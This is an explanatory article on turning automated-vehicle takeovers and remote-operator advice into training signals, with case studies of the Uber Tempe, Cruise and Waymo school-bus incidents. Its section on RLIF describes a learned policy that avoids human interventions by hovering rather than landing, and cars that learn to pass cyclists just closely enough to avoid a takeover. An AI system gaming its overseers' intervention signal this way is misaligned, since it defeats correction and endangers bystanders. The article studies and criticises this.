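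The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. The count includes changing the system's target speed with a lever, which is not strictly a takeover because the system keeps driving. With every driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions came from personal preference. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, mostly giving way and stopping at red lights. Wrong information, such as an undetected vehicle or a misread speed limit, accounted for 12.3%.

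Drivers' most common preference was to go faster. They made more than a fifth of all interventions to exceed the speed limit on a straight road. In another tenth, they changed when the car responded to a new speed limit, usually by accelerating before reaching the sign for a higher one.

Drivers differed a good deal. Two of the 17 never set the target speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the late slowdowns for a lower limit. Their different routes may explain some of this variation, but a driver can exceed the speed limit on almost any road.

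Schwager and colleagues suggest adapting such systems to each driver's interventions. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied, and all 17 said they would be happier if they had to intervene less. A car that learned from these interventions would need fewer corrections, but its choices would not be more ethical. It would learn to speed, which would put pedestrians at greater risk to satisfy its owner.

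### Why California stopped counting disengagements

In 2014, California began requiring companies with testing permits to file disengagement reports, which recorded each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, although companies questioned their value.

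People still used the reports to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated that Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025 (244 disengagements in 157,561 miles), down from 2,044 in 2024 (103 in 210,544 miles). Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to more difficult streets or told its safety drivers to take over sooner.

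According to The Robot Report, each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* adds that companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, and drivers differ in what makes them doubtful. Suppose two companies have identical cars that fail once every 10,000 miles. One company's drivers also take over as a precaution once every 1,000 miles, and the other's once every 5,000. The first company will report about 900 miles per disengagement and the second about 3,300. The second company's cars will look nearly four times as good only because its safety drivers are less cautious.

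The reports also left out commercial services and testing in other states. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

California has now abolished them under new rules, announced on 28 April 2026 in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must report every month on takeovers in which a safety driver responded to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must give the cause, such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. They must include a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless. A separate monthly report covers driverless cars that get stuck.

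Companies must also report hard braking by the automation on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. These reports will include the type of object the system detected, its distance and the closing speed, which is enough to calculate time-to-collision. They will therefore give some information about whom the car was braking for, though not on slow residential streets. The new reporting duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, so the earliest they could begin was late August 2026.

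In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV objects that the old counts included precautionary takeovers as well as routine ones, and companies had argued much the same. This is a good reason to stop using the counts to measure how often the technology fails. But safety drivers are most likely to have made a judgement about risk in the precautionary takeovers. If a car is working properly but passes a cyclist more closely than the safety driver thinks is right, and the driver takes over, the company may not have to report it. The company can still learn from its own log, but the public may never hear of the disagreement.

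### Working out the reason from a log

None of these researchers' categories for drivers' reasons describes a dilemma. In most of the takeovers they recorded, the driver wanted to turn, stop, change lanes or drive at a different speed. Even when a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, the driver could usually brake. Dilemmas may still occur, but an event that happens once in 100,000 takeovers would have only about a 15% chance of appearing in a dataset the size of ADAS-TO. Engineers who want to learn ethical choices from takeovers will therefore have to look for them in small changes of speed and distance, whose meaning depends on why the driver made them.

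The obvious explanation for a takeover can be wrong. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's participants saw a woman with a dog standing on a corner and turned the system off. The driver thought that the car was "probably not gonna hit this woman and her dog" but might make an embarrassingly bad turn in front of them. An engineer who found this takeover in a log could easily and mistakenly conclude that the driver was protecting a pedestrian.

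Asking drivers why they took over, as Schwager and colleagues did, is more reliable than guessing, but it takes a lot of work. They had to discard data from nine of their 26 participants because of poor annotations, faulty recording equipment and other problems. Drivers also can't always explain their actions, and someone who braked within half a second may only be able to guess why. One group's answers may not apply to another group, such as the drivers of the Chinese fleet that Ren and colleagues studied.

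A company could instead ask a random sample of drivers, right after a takeover, why they took over, and use their answers to check how well its software guesses the reasons for the other takeovers. With 300 answers about takeovers near cyclists, it could estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of drivers who had wanted to give the cyclist more room.

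## Case reports of safety drivers and remote operators

Private drivers often take over for personal reasons, such as wanting to go faster. Safety drivers and remote operators are paid to keep people safe, and their companies tell them when to step in, so their interventions might be better evidence of how a human thinks a car should handle risk. Few of their logs are public, and the best-documented cases are crashes and traffic violations, because investigators could obtain the recordings. These cases are not typical, but they show in detail what the human could see and how much the company had already decided.

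### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, obtained the car's data and the video from a camera facing the safety driver. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

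| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
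| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it could not use them to predict her path. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

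Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. When the software predicted the collision, the car had about 22 metres left. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

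An attentive driver could have stopped. At 20 metres per second, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate needs about 59 metres, so the driver had to notice the danger at least 2.9 seconds before impact. The pedestrian had been in plain view for longer than that. But Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. A driver who followed this instruction might have watched the road the whole time and still braked too late.

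This driver was not watching the road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she first told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's display and had not been using either of her phones. Phone records later showed that one phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

The log of this takeover contains a turn of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braking 0.7 seconds after it. A model that copied these actions would learn nothing useful. Treating the driving before a takeover as accepted by the human would be worse, because more than five seconds of a fatal approach would then count as acceptable. Uber learned more from the car's own data, and its changes to the software did not depend on what the human had done. Its engineers made the software keep each object's history, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and brake without the delay. In Uber's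 simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### What remote operators see and control

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run automated vehicles what their remote operators do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its operators can only give advice, and that if a lorry gets no answer, it will do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that its operators can see and hear what the car does, see what it plans to do next, and suggest a path. The car then decides whether to follow that path.

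Waymo's operators also give advice when a car requests it. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo's reply gives the average response time only as "a matter of seconds", and the car has usually resolved the question by itself before the operator answers. Operators are not meant to help avoid collisions and would be far too slow to do so.

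Tesla allows its operators to do more. Its letter says that as a last resort they can take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. This remote driving counts as a takeover. Waymo has a tool with which an operator can make a stopped car move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

Waymo also claims that Chinese companies use remote driving. As a competitor, Waymo may be biased, but Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in China, has itself advertised a remote driving service since 2020. Logs from such a service could show a human steering around a hazard, whereas a remote assistance log may contain only a question and a one-word answer.

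Network delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its workforce. The extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the time an operator needs to understand a scene.

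All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the industry's remote staff as "a small army", but Waymo says it has only about 70 operators on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Those cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an operator works. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each request and was busy half the time would answer 60 requests an hour, or one for about every six miles driven. Waymo's staffing figure is therefore compatible with either frequent or rare help.

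### The Cruise taxi that moved on

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman recommends assuming that these reports present the company as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that wrote the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

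The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped after 1.8 seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and its engineers had programmed it to pull over after one. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, when it detected a slipping wheel.

The remote operators, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. They could see and hear from slightly delayed video that it had hit someone, but they would have had only a few seconds to understand the scene and intervene. Cruise's engineers had made the important decision much earlier, when they allowed the car to move after a collision without a human's permission. Koopman suggests that the engineers may have been responding to public criticism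 of Cruise taxis that had stopped and blocked traffic, and argues that the car should have waited for an operator. Waiting would have briefly blocked a lane, but moving made the pedestrian's injuries much worse.

The taxi had already made a less dramatic choice about risk several seconds before the crash. As the pedestrian walked across its lane on a crosswalk, it accelerated towards her from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the car gained a second or two by leaving itself less room to react to anything unexpected, and the pedestrian bore nearly all of that risk. Koopman points out that Californian law requires drivers to slow down in this situation. Nobody was in the car, but a safety driver might have braked and left a record of disagreement with the software.

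A collection of takeovers would therefore miss both choices. Even the 14-second video that the car sent to the remote operators showed the collision but not the dragging. Engineers with the full recording can infer that, after hitting someone, a car should not move until it knows where that person is, but no human action in the log demonstrates this.

Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars, too, are designed to pull over after a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed the collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child, who suffered minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote operator called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. After the 2023 Cruise crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

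### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered no, and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

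The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated images. Both seem unlikely, because the operator was in Michigan and a normal delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden the signals on a bus that the car had already stopped for.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself. In Austin, the car requested help because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the advice it received.

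Waymo's engineers had decided that a car should wait for a bus with active signals and that it could act on a human's answer when in doubt, so the operator only had to say whether the signals were active. Using the operator's wrong answer as a training label would teach the model that flashing lights and extended stop arms do not count as active signals. Engineers would also be wrong to infer from the answer that the operator thought it acceptable to pass a bus while children were boarding. They could correct this label because the bus's cameras recorded the signals, but most remote operators' answers cannot be checked against an independent recording.

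The car's software was also under suspicion. Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 over earlier violations near school buses and said it had finished updating their software by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the federal road safety regulator was investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. As the January case shows, a car with better software could still break the law if it keeps asking humans who sometimes answer wrongly.

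Other failures endanger people the car never detects. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's taxis disrupting emergency responses, even though they may reduce many of the risks of human driving. Texas is introducing licensing and requiring emergency plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). If a stopped taxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, the person most at risk may be a patient several streets away. The taxi's log would show a stationary car and no imminent collision, and an operator who looked only through its cameras might see no reason to hurry.

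### Testing among people who never agreed

A company that wants to learn from takeovers has a reason to let its safety drivers wait, because if they step in early, engineers cannot be sure what the car would have done. In 2024, Business Insider reported that some Tesla test drivers said trainers had encouraged them to let the software continue for as long as possible. Tesla's 2026 letter to Markey describes how it trains remote operators but does not discuss test drivers. Uber's instruction in Tempe, which the NTSB documented, had a similar effect, though Uber may have had a different reason for it.

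Waiting to take over is less safe, because at 45 mph each extra second uses up 20 metres in which the car could have been stopping. Engineers also have less need than before to wait and see what the software would do, because they can rebuild the scene in simulation, as Ren and colleagues did, and let the software continue there. The simulator experiments also suggested that early corrections are better evidence of a driver's values. So a company that mainly wanted to learn how humans think risk should be shared would tell its safety drivers to take over as soon as they felt uneasy and to explain why afterwards.

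Safety drivers have at least accepted the job, but the pedestrian in Tempe and the children in Austin had not agreed to take part in a test. Medical researchers normally need consent from the people they experiment on, but a company cannot ask everyone who might cross the road. Learner drivers also endanger people who have not consented, and most people accept this because learners must follow rules set by a government that answers to the public. The same argument could justify testing automated cars, but only where such rules exist. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no safety-focused process for approving tests, and recommended requiring companies to explain in advance how they will deal with inattentive safety drivers.

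Uber's changes after the crash show that it could have made its tests much safer. A few months before the crash, it had gone from two safety drivers per car to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

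Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours. Waymo refused, and the district's assistant chief of police said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment", School Bus Fleet reports. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend its service, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead.

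Waymo says that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five other vehicles did in the January incident. If a pause led people to travel with worse drivers, it could increase the total harm. But the district was asking about only a few hours a day and one group of children. A low average crash rate across a whole city does not justify a known and avoidable risk to them, particularly when avoiding it would mostly have meant longer waits for taxis.

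### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

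The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB also named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had relied on her attention as its main protection in an emergency but had done little to maintain it.

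There is still a good case for holding her responsible. She had accepted a paid duty to protect other people, Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers, and she could have put the phone away. The difficulty of staying alert for hours might excuse a lapse of a few seconds, but not watching a television programme. If safety drivers were never answerable for such behaviour, pedestrians would lose a protection that they depend on. The company can be held responsible as well as the driver. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a private driver who had been using Tesla's Autopilot 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. The response to the Tempe crash fell short because prosecutors charged only the driver, though several people at Uber had made decisions that contributed to the death.

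The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven say that humans have meaningful control over an automated system when two conditions hold. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for the results. Having someone at the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for such control. Uber's car failed the first condition because it did not respond properly to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. In the Cruise case, the remote operators could hardly have met the second, since the car was already moving when they connected. The people who had approved how the car would behave after a collision were much better placed to meet it.

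In that case, most of the consequences did fall on the company. California suspended Cruise's permits, and eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive. But the authorities acted largely because of what Cruise had told them. Cruise says its lawyers' review did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators, although staff had not verbally pointed out the dragging to them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The fine punished the company for concealing what the car had done, but did not settle who was responsible for letting it move.

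The Austin operator's mistake was different in kind from the Tempe driver's, because a person can work conscientiously and still answer a question wrongly. In its letter, Waymo says that it measures operators on correctness and speed, and that after a mistake it immediately withdraws their certification until they have had more training. Retraining is reasonable, but the company also chose the wording of the question and let the car pass a bus on the basis of a single answer.

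Such penalties can also affect what engineers learn from safety drivers and remote operators. A safety driver who has seen a colleague prosecuted may take over at the slightest doubt, while a remote operator with a response-time target may answer before looking carefully. Their logs would then partly reflect what they expected to be punished for, which may differ from how much risk they thought it right to impose on a pedestrian.

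## How a takeover is turned into a training signal

Before a driving model can learn from a takeover log, engineers have to convert the log into a training signal, such as an action to copy, a penalty, or a comparison between two actions. Each conversion relies on an assumption about the human, for example that they drive well or that they react as soon as something goes wrong. Most of these assumptions would have been wrong for the safety driver in Tempe, who began braking after the impact. Milder failures of these assumptions are harder to spot and probably more common.

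The log of an ordinary late reaction shows how the methods differ. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian in the road, and it is 20 metres from the point where it has to stop. The steady braking it needs is

needed braking = speed² / (2 × distance)

or 100 / 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared, a fairly gentle stop. The software does not brake. The driver does so one second later, when the car has covered half the distance, and then needs 5 metres per second squared.

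| Time | Distance left | Speed | Needed braking | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | Car holds its speed |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 10 m/s | 3.3 m/s² | Car holds its speed |
| 1 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | Driver takes over and brakes |
| 2 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | Driver keeps braking |
| 3 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | – | Car has stopped |

The car stops in time, but braking earlier would have been safer for the pedestrian and for anyone following behind. On a wet road where the tyres allowed a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, braking late would have ended in a collision at about 16 km/h, while braking early would still have stopped the car in time. A good training method should therefore teach the car to brake at 20 metres, even though the driver never did.

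### Copying the human's actions

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger to deal with the drift that affects plain imitation. Engineers train a policy on an expert's driving. They let that policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. Then they add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

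Ross and colleagues proved limits on how much worse than the expert each kind of policy can do:

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ T² × ε

extra cost of DAgger ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

T is the number of actions, each of which carries a penalty between 0 and 1. For plain imitation, ε is the error rate in situations the expert gets into. For DAgger, ε is the best available policy's error rate in situations the learning policies got into. In the earlier example of 100 actions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 for plain imitation and 0.1 × u plus the constant for DAgger.

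The guarantee therefore depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. u is small when the expert can recover quickly. If the car holds its speed for a tenth of a second at 20 metres, the braking needed rises only from 2.5 to 2.6 m/s². At 6 metres, the same delay raises it from 8.3 m/s², about the most a car can manage on a dry road, to 10 m/s², and not even an expert can prevent the collision. DAgger also needs many rounds of training, roughly in proportion to u × T, and an expert who will label every situation. The guarantee only compares the policy with the expert, so a policy that copies someone who passes cyclists too closely can still satisfy it.

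DAgger would get the right training signal from the braking log if an expert labelled the first moment "brake at 2.5". The log contains no such label, because the driver did nothing at 20 metres. Engineers would have to ask someone afterwards, and that person would answer at a desk, much like a survey participant.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that people label badly when their actions have no effect on the car, or when control keeps switching between them and the software. In their human-gated version, the software drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The software adds only the human's actions during this recovery to the training data.

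Kelly and colleagues' policy had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. They started with 10,000 examples of human driving and added up to five rounds of about 2,000 each. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times in its first 5,000 samples. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also had better learning curves in their simulations.

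HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to estimate when its policy is unreliable. The policy consists of several neural networks, and "doubt" measures how much their outputs differ. The software records the doubt at each takeover and uses the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it. A later variant, ThriftyDAgger, uses estimates of novelty and risk to decide when a human should step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026).

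HG-DAgger would store the driver's actions in the braking log from 10 metres onwards. The new policy would learn to brake at 5 metres per second squared when the car is 10 metres away, but it would have no new example for the second before that, so it would probably hold its speed until then and brake hard. If doubt rises as the car gets closer, late takeovers would also raise the threshold, and the software would count the missing second as safe. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that their method is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations, which is the case for many private drivers.

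### Penalising what led to the takeover

It is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would be worse than one that avoided the situation. Their method ignores the quality of the human's action and uses only its timing. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise

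total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward for one action and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

This can change what the policy does in the missing second. If the car acts ten times a second, the penalty falls on the action at 11 metres. That is nine actions after the one at 20 metres, so with γ = 0.99, holding speed from 20 metres onwards has a value of −0.99⁹, or about −0.91. The policy can therefore learn to brake earlier than the driver ever did.

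But the policy has no reason to brake at 20 metres. Suppose this driver takes over only when stopping needs a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. A car that starts braking at 12 metres needs 4.2, so the driver does not take over. Once the policy has learned to brake at 12 metres, holding speed at 20 metres no longer leads to a takeover, and the value of holding speed there returns to 0. Braking from 20 metres and braking from 12 then earn the same reward.

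*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses this problem in general. It measures how informative a human's takeovers are by the largest difference in true quality between any two policies that both keep takeovers to a minimum. If the human objects to every action except the best one, only one policy remains and the difference is zero. If the human objects only to a single bad action, a great many policies remain, some of them useless. In a lunar landing game where a simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it came down too fast near the ground, the policy trained with RLIF learned to stay in the air.

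Their own method, RIFT, chooses among the remaining policies by staying close to the old one:

score = −takeovers − ω × difference from the old policy

where ω sets how much the difference matters. They prove that the best policy under this score never leads to more takeovers than the old policy, and in their experiments RIFT improved performance even when takeovers were rare or uninformative. This is sensible if the old policy was mostly good. In the braking example, however, the old policy is the one that failed to brake, so staying close to it may favour the car that waits until 12 metres. The same would apply to a car that passes cyclists with less room than it should but just enough that nobody takes over.

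RLIF also needs the human to take over at the right moments. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated humans whose skill and judgement they could set separately. In one task, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk, and the simulated human could reach only about 20% of a good score. When this human usually took over only if its own action would have been clearly better, RLIF reached 103% of the good score, compared with 12% for HG-DAgger. With random takeovers, RLIF reached only 19%. A bad driver may therefore still be a useful teacher if they can tell when the car is driving badly, but Luo and colleagues built that ability into the simulation.

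### Learning from the moments when nobody takes over

A driver who leaves the automation on may be satisfied with it. Some methods therefore treat the car's actions before a takeover as examples to imitate, but weight them differently from the driver's actions. In the braking log, this would teach the car to hold its speed at 20 metres.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a more careful model of why people do nothing. In simplified form, it is

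probability of a takeover = Φ(value of the human's action − value the human expects from the car's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The constant c stands for the effort of taking over. The human has to decide before seeing what the car will do next, so the model uses what the human expects the car to do. One neural network learns how the human would drive, and another learns what the human expects the car to do. Both networks learn from all the recorded moments, with and without takeovers.

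What the driver expected the car to do greatly affects what can be learned from the missing second. Suppose that c is 1 and that braking at 20 metres would be better than holding speed by 3 units. For simplicity, assume the driver makes one decision at that point. A driver who expected the car to hold its speed would take over with probability Φ(3 − 1), or about 98%. If that driver did nothing, it would be strong evidence that the difference was much smaller than 3, and so that holding speed was acceptable.

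A driver who was 90% sure the car was about to brake would see an expected difference of only 0.3 and would do nothing with a probability of 76%. If holding speed had been as good as braking, that probability would be 84%. The two probabilities are so close that the driver's inaction is almost no evidence of whether braking was better. If the driver had not seen the pedestrian, it is no evidence at all.

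Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. It also uses only the current moment, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. Engineers set c by hand for each task, and a higher value makes inaction weaker evidence that the human approved. The model nevertheless did well with little data. A robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. But those participants were watching the robot closely and had seen a demonstration of what it could do, so they knew much more about it than most drivers know about new software.

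### Comparing two actions

Preference losses treat a takeover as a judgement that the human's action was better than the car's. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use the loss

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln P(preferred action) − ln P(rejected action)])

where P is the probability that the policy gives to an action, β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the policy to make the loss smaller. Suppose that at 10 metres the policy brakes with a probability of 10% and holds its speed with a probability of 90%. With β = 1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If training reverses the two probabilities, it falls to 0.1.

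The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A policy that brakes 1% of the time, holds its speed 0.1% of the time and otherwise accelerates would also have a loss of 0.1. Cai and colleagues prevent this by adding an ordinary imitation loss, which trains the policy to give the human's action a high probability.

Engineers developed several versions of this loss for language models. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces each log-probability with its change since the start of training, which discourages the model from drifting far from its old behaviour. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model, averages the log-probability over the length of each answer, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a set margin. The averaging stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long, so it should matter little for driving paths that all last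 six seconds.

These losses need two actions from the same situation. The braking log provides such a pair at 10 metres, where the driver braked and the car would presumably have held its speed, but at 20 metres it contains only the car's action. Unpaired losses need only a label of acceptable or unacceptable for each action, so engineers can use a rejected action without knowing what the human would have preferred. Ren and colleagues mention APO, a method for robot arms that takes these labels from human takeovers. Someone still has to decide whether to label the car's action at 20 metres acceptable or unacceptable.

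Cai and colleagues extend each takeover forwards in time. They use software to predict where the car would have gone without the human, and assume that the human would have preferred the same correction at each of the next few predicted positions. In the example, this would create pairs at 9 metres, 8 metres and so on, each labelling braking at 5 metres per second squared as better than holding speed. But at 9 metres, stopping in time already requires braking at 5.6, and at 5 metres it requires 10. Cai and colleagues prove that using more predicted positions covers more dangerous situations but makes the labels less accurate.

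None of these pairs covers the second before the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) criticises methods that learn only from what follows a takeover because they leave the car with narrow safety margins. Its system, TakeVLA, adds training on the moments before the takeover. Cai and colleagues instead show the human the car's predicted path while it is driving. A driver who sees on the screen that the path runs through the pedestrian may brake at 20 metres, and the log then contains the right example.

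### How often the human's correction is better

All of these methods assume that people take over at sensible moments, and all except RLIF and RIFT also assume that the corrections are good. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and they controlled it for about 40,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a reference model for each task to estimate how good any action was.

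By this estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If people had corrected at random, the figure might have been near 50%. When each takeover was measured as a whole, 30.1% of them left the robot further from completing its task than before.

These figures are weak evidence of how often drivers are right, because the participants steered the arm with a special mouse, while most drivers have years of practice with a brake pedal. The reference model could also undervalue a good correction that was part of a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. But the study shows that engineers should not assume a correction is better just because a human made it.

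The findings about timing may matter more for driving. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people took over. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, whereas the simulated humans in RLIF reacted to individual bad actions. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. Wang and Zhou's drivers did respond to weak braking by the car, but accounting for this also improved predictions only slightly.

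If drivers also take over out of impatience when progress stalls, penalising takeovers could teach a car the wrong values. Each time a driver took over to squeeze past a cyclist, RLIF would penalise the car for waiting, so the car would learn to pass sooner.

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, treats human corrections as suggestions. It gives a small bonus to actions taken under human control, so the policy tries similar actions more often. A separate task reward determines what counts as success. The bonus must not affect the estimated value of earlier situations. Otherwise the software in the braking example might learn to value being 10 metres from a pedestrian at full speed, because the bonus starts there.

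In the tests, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods. For a car, someone would have to write the task reward, including how heavily to penalize frightening a pedestrian or delaying a passenger. The bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, so takeovers would help the car learn faster, but its final choices would depend mainly on the task reward.

### Asking drivers how late they were

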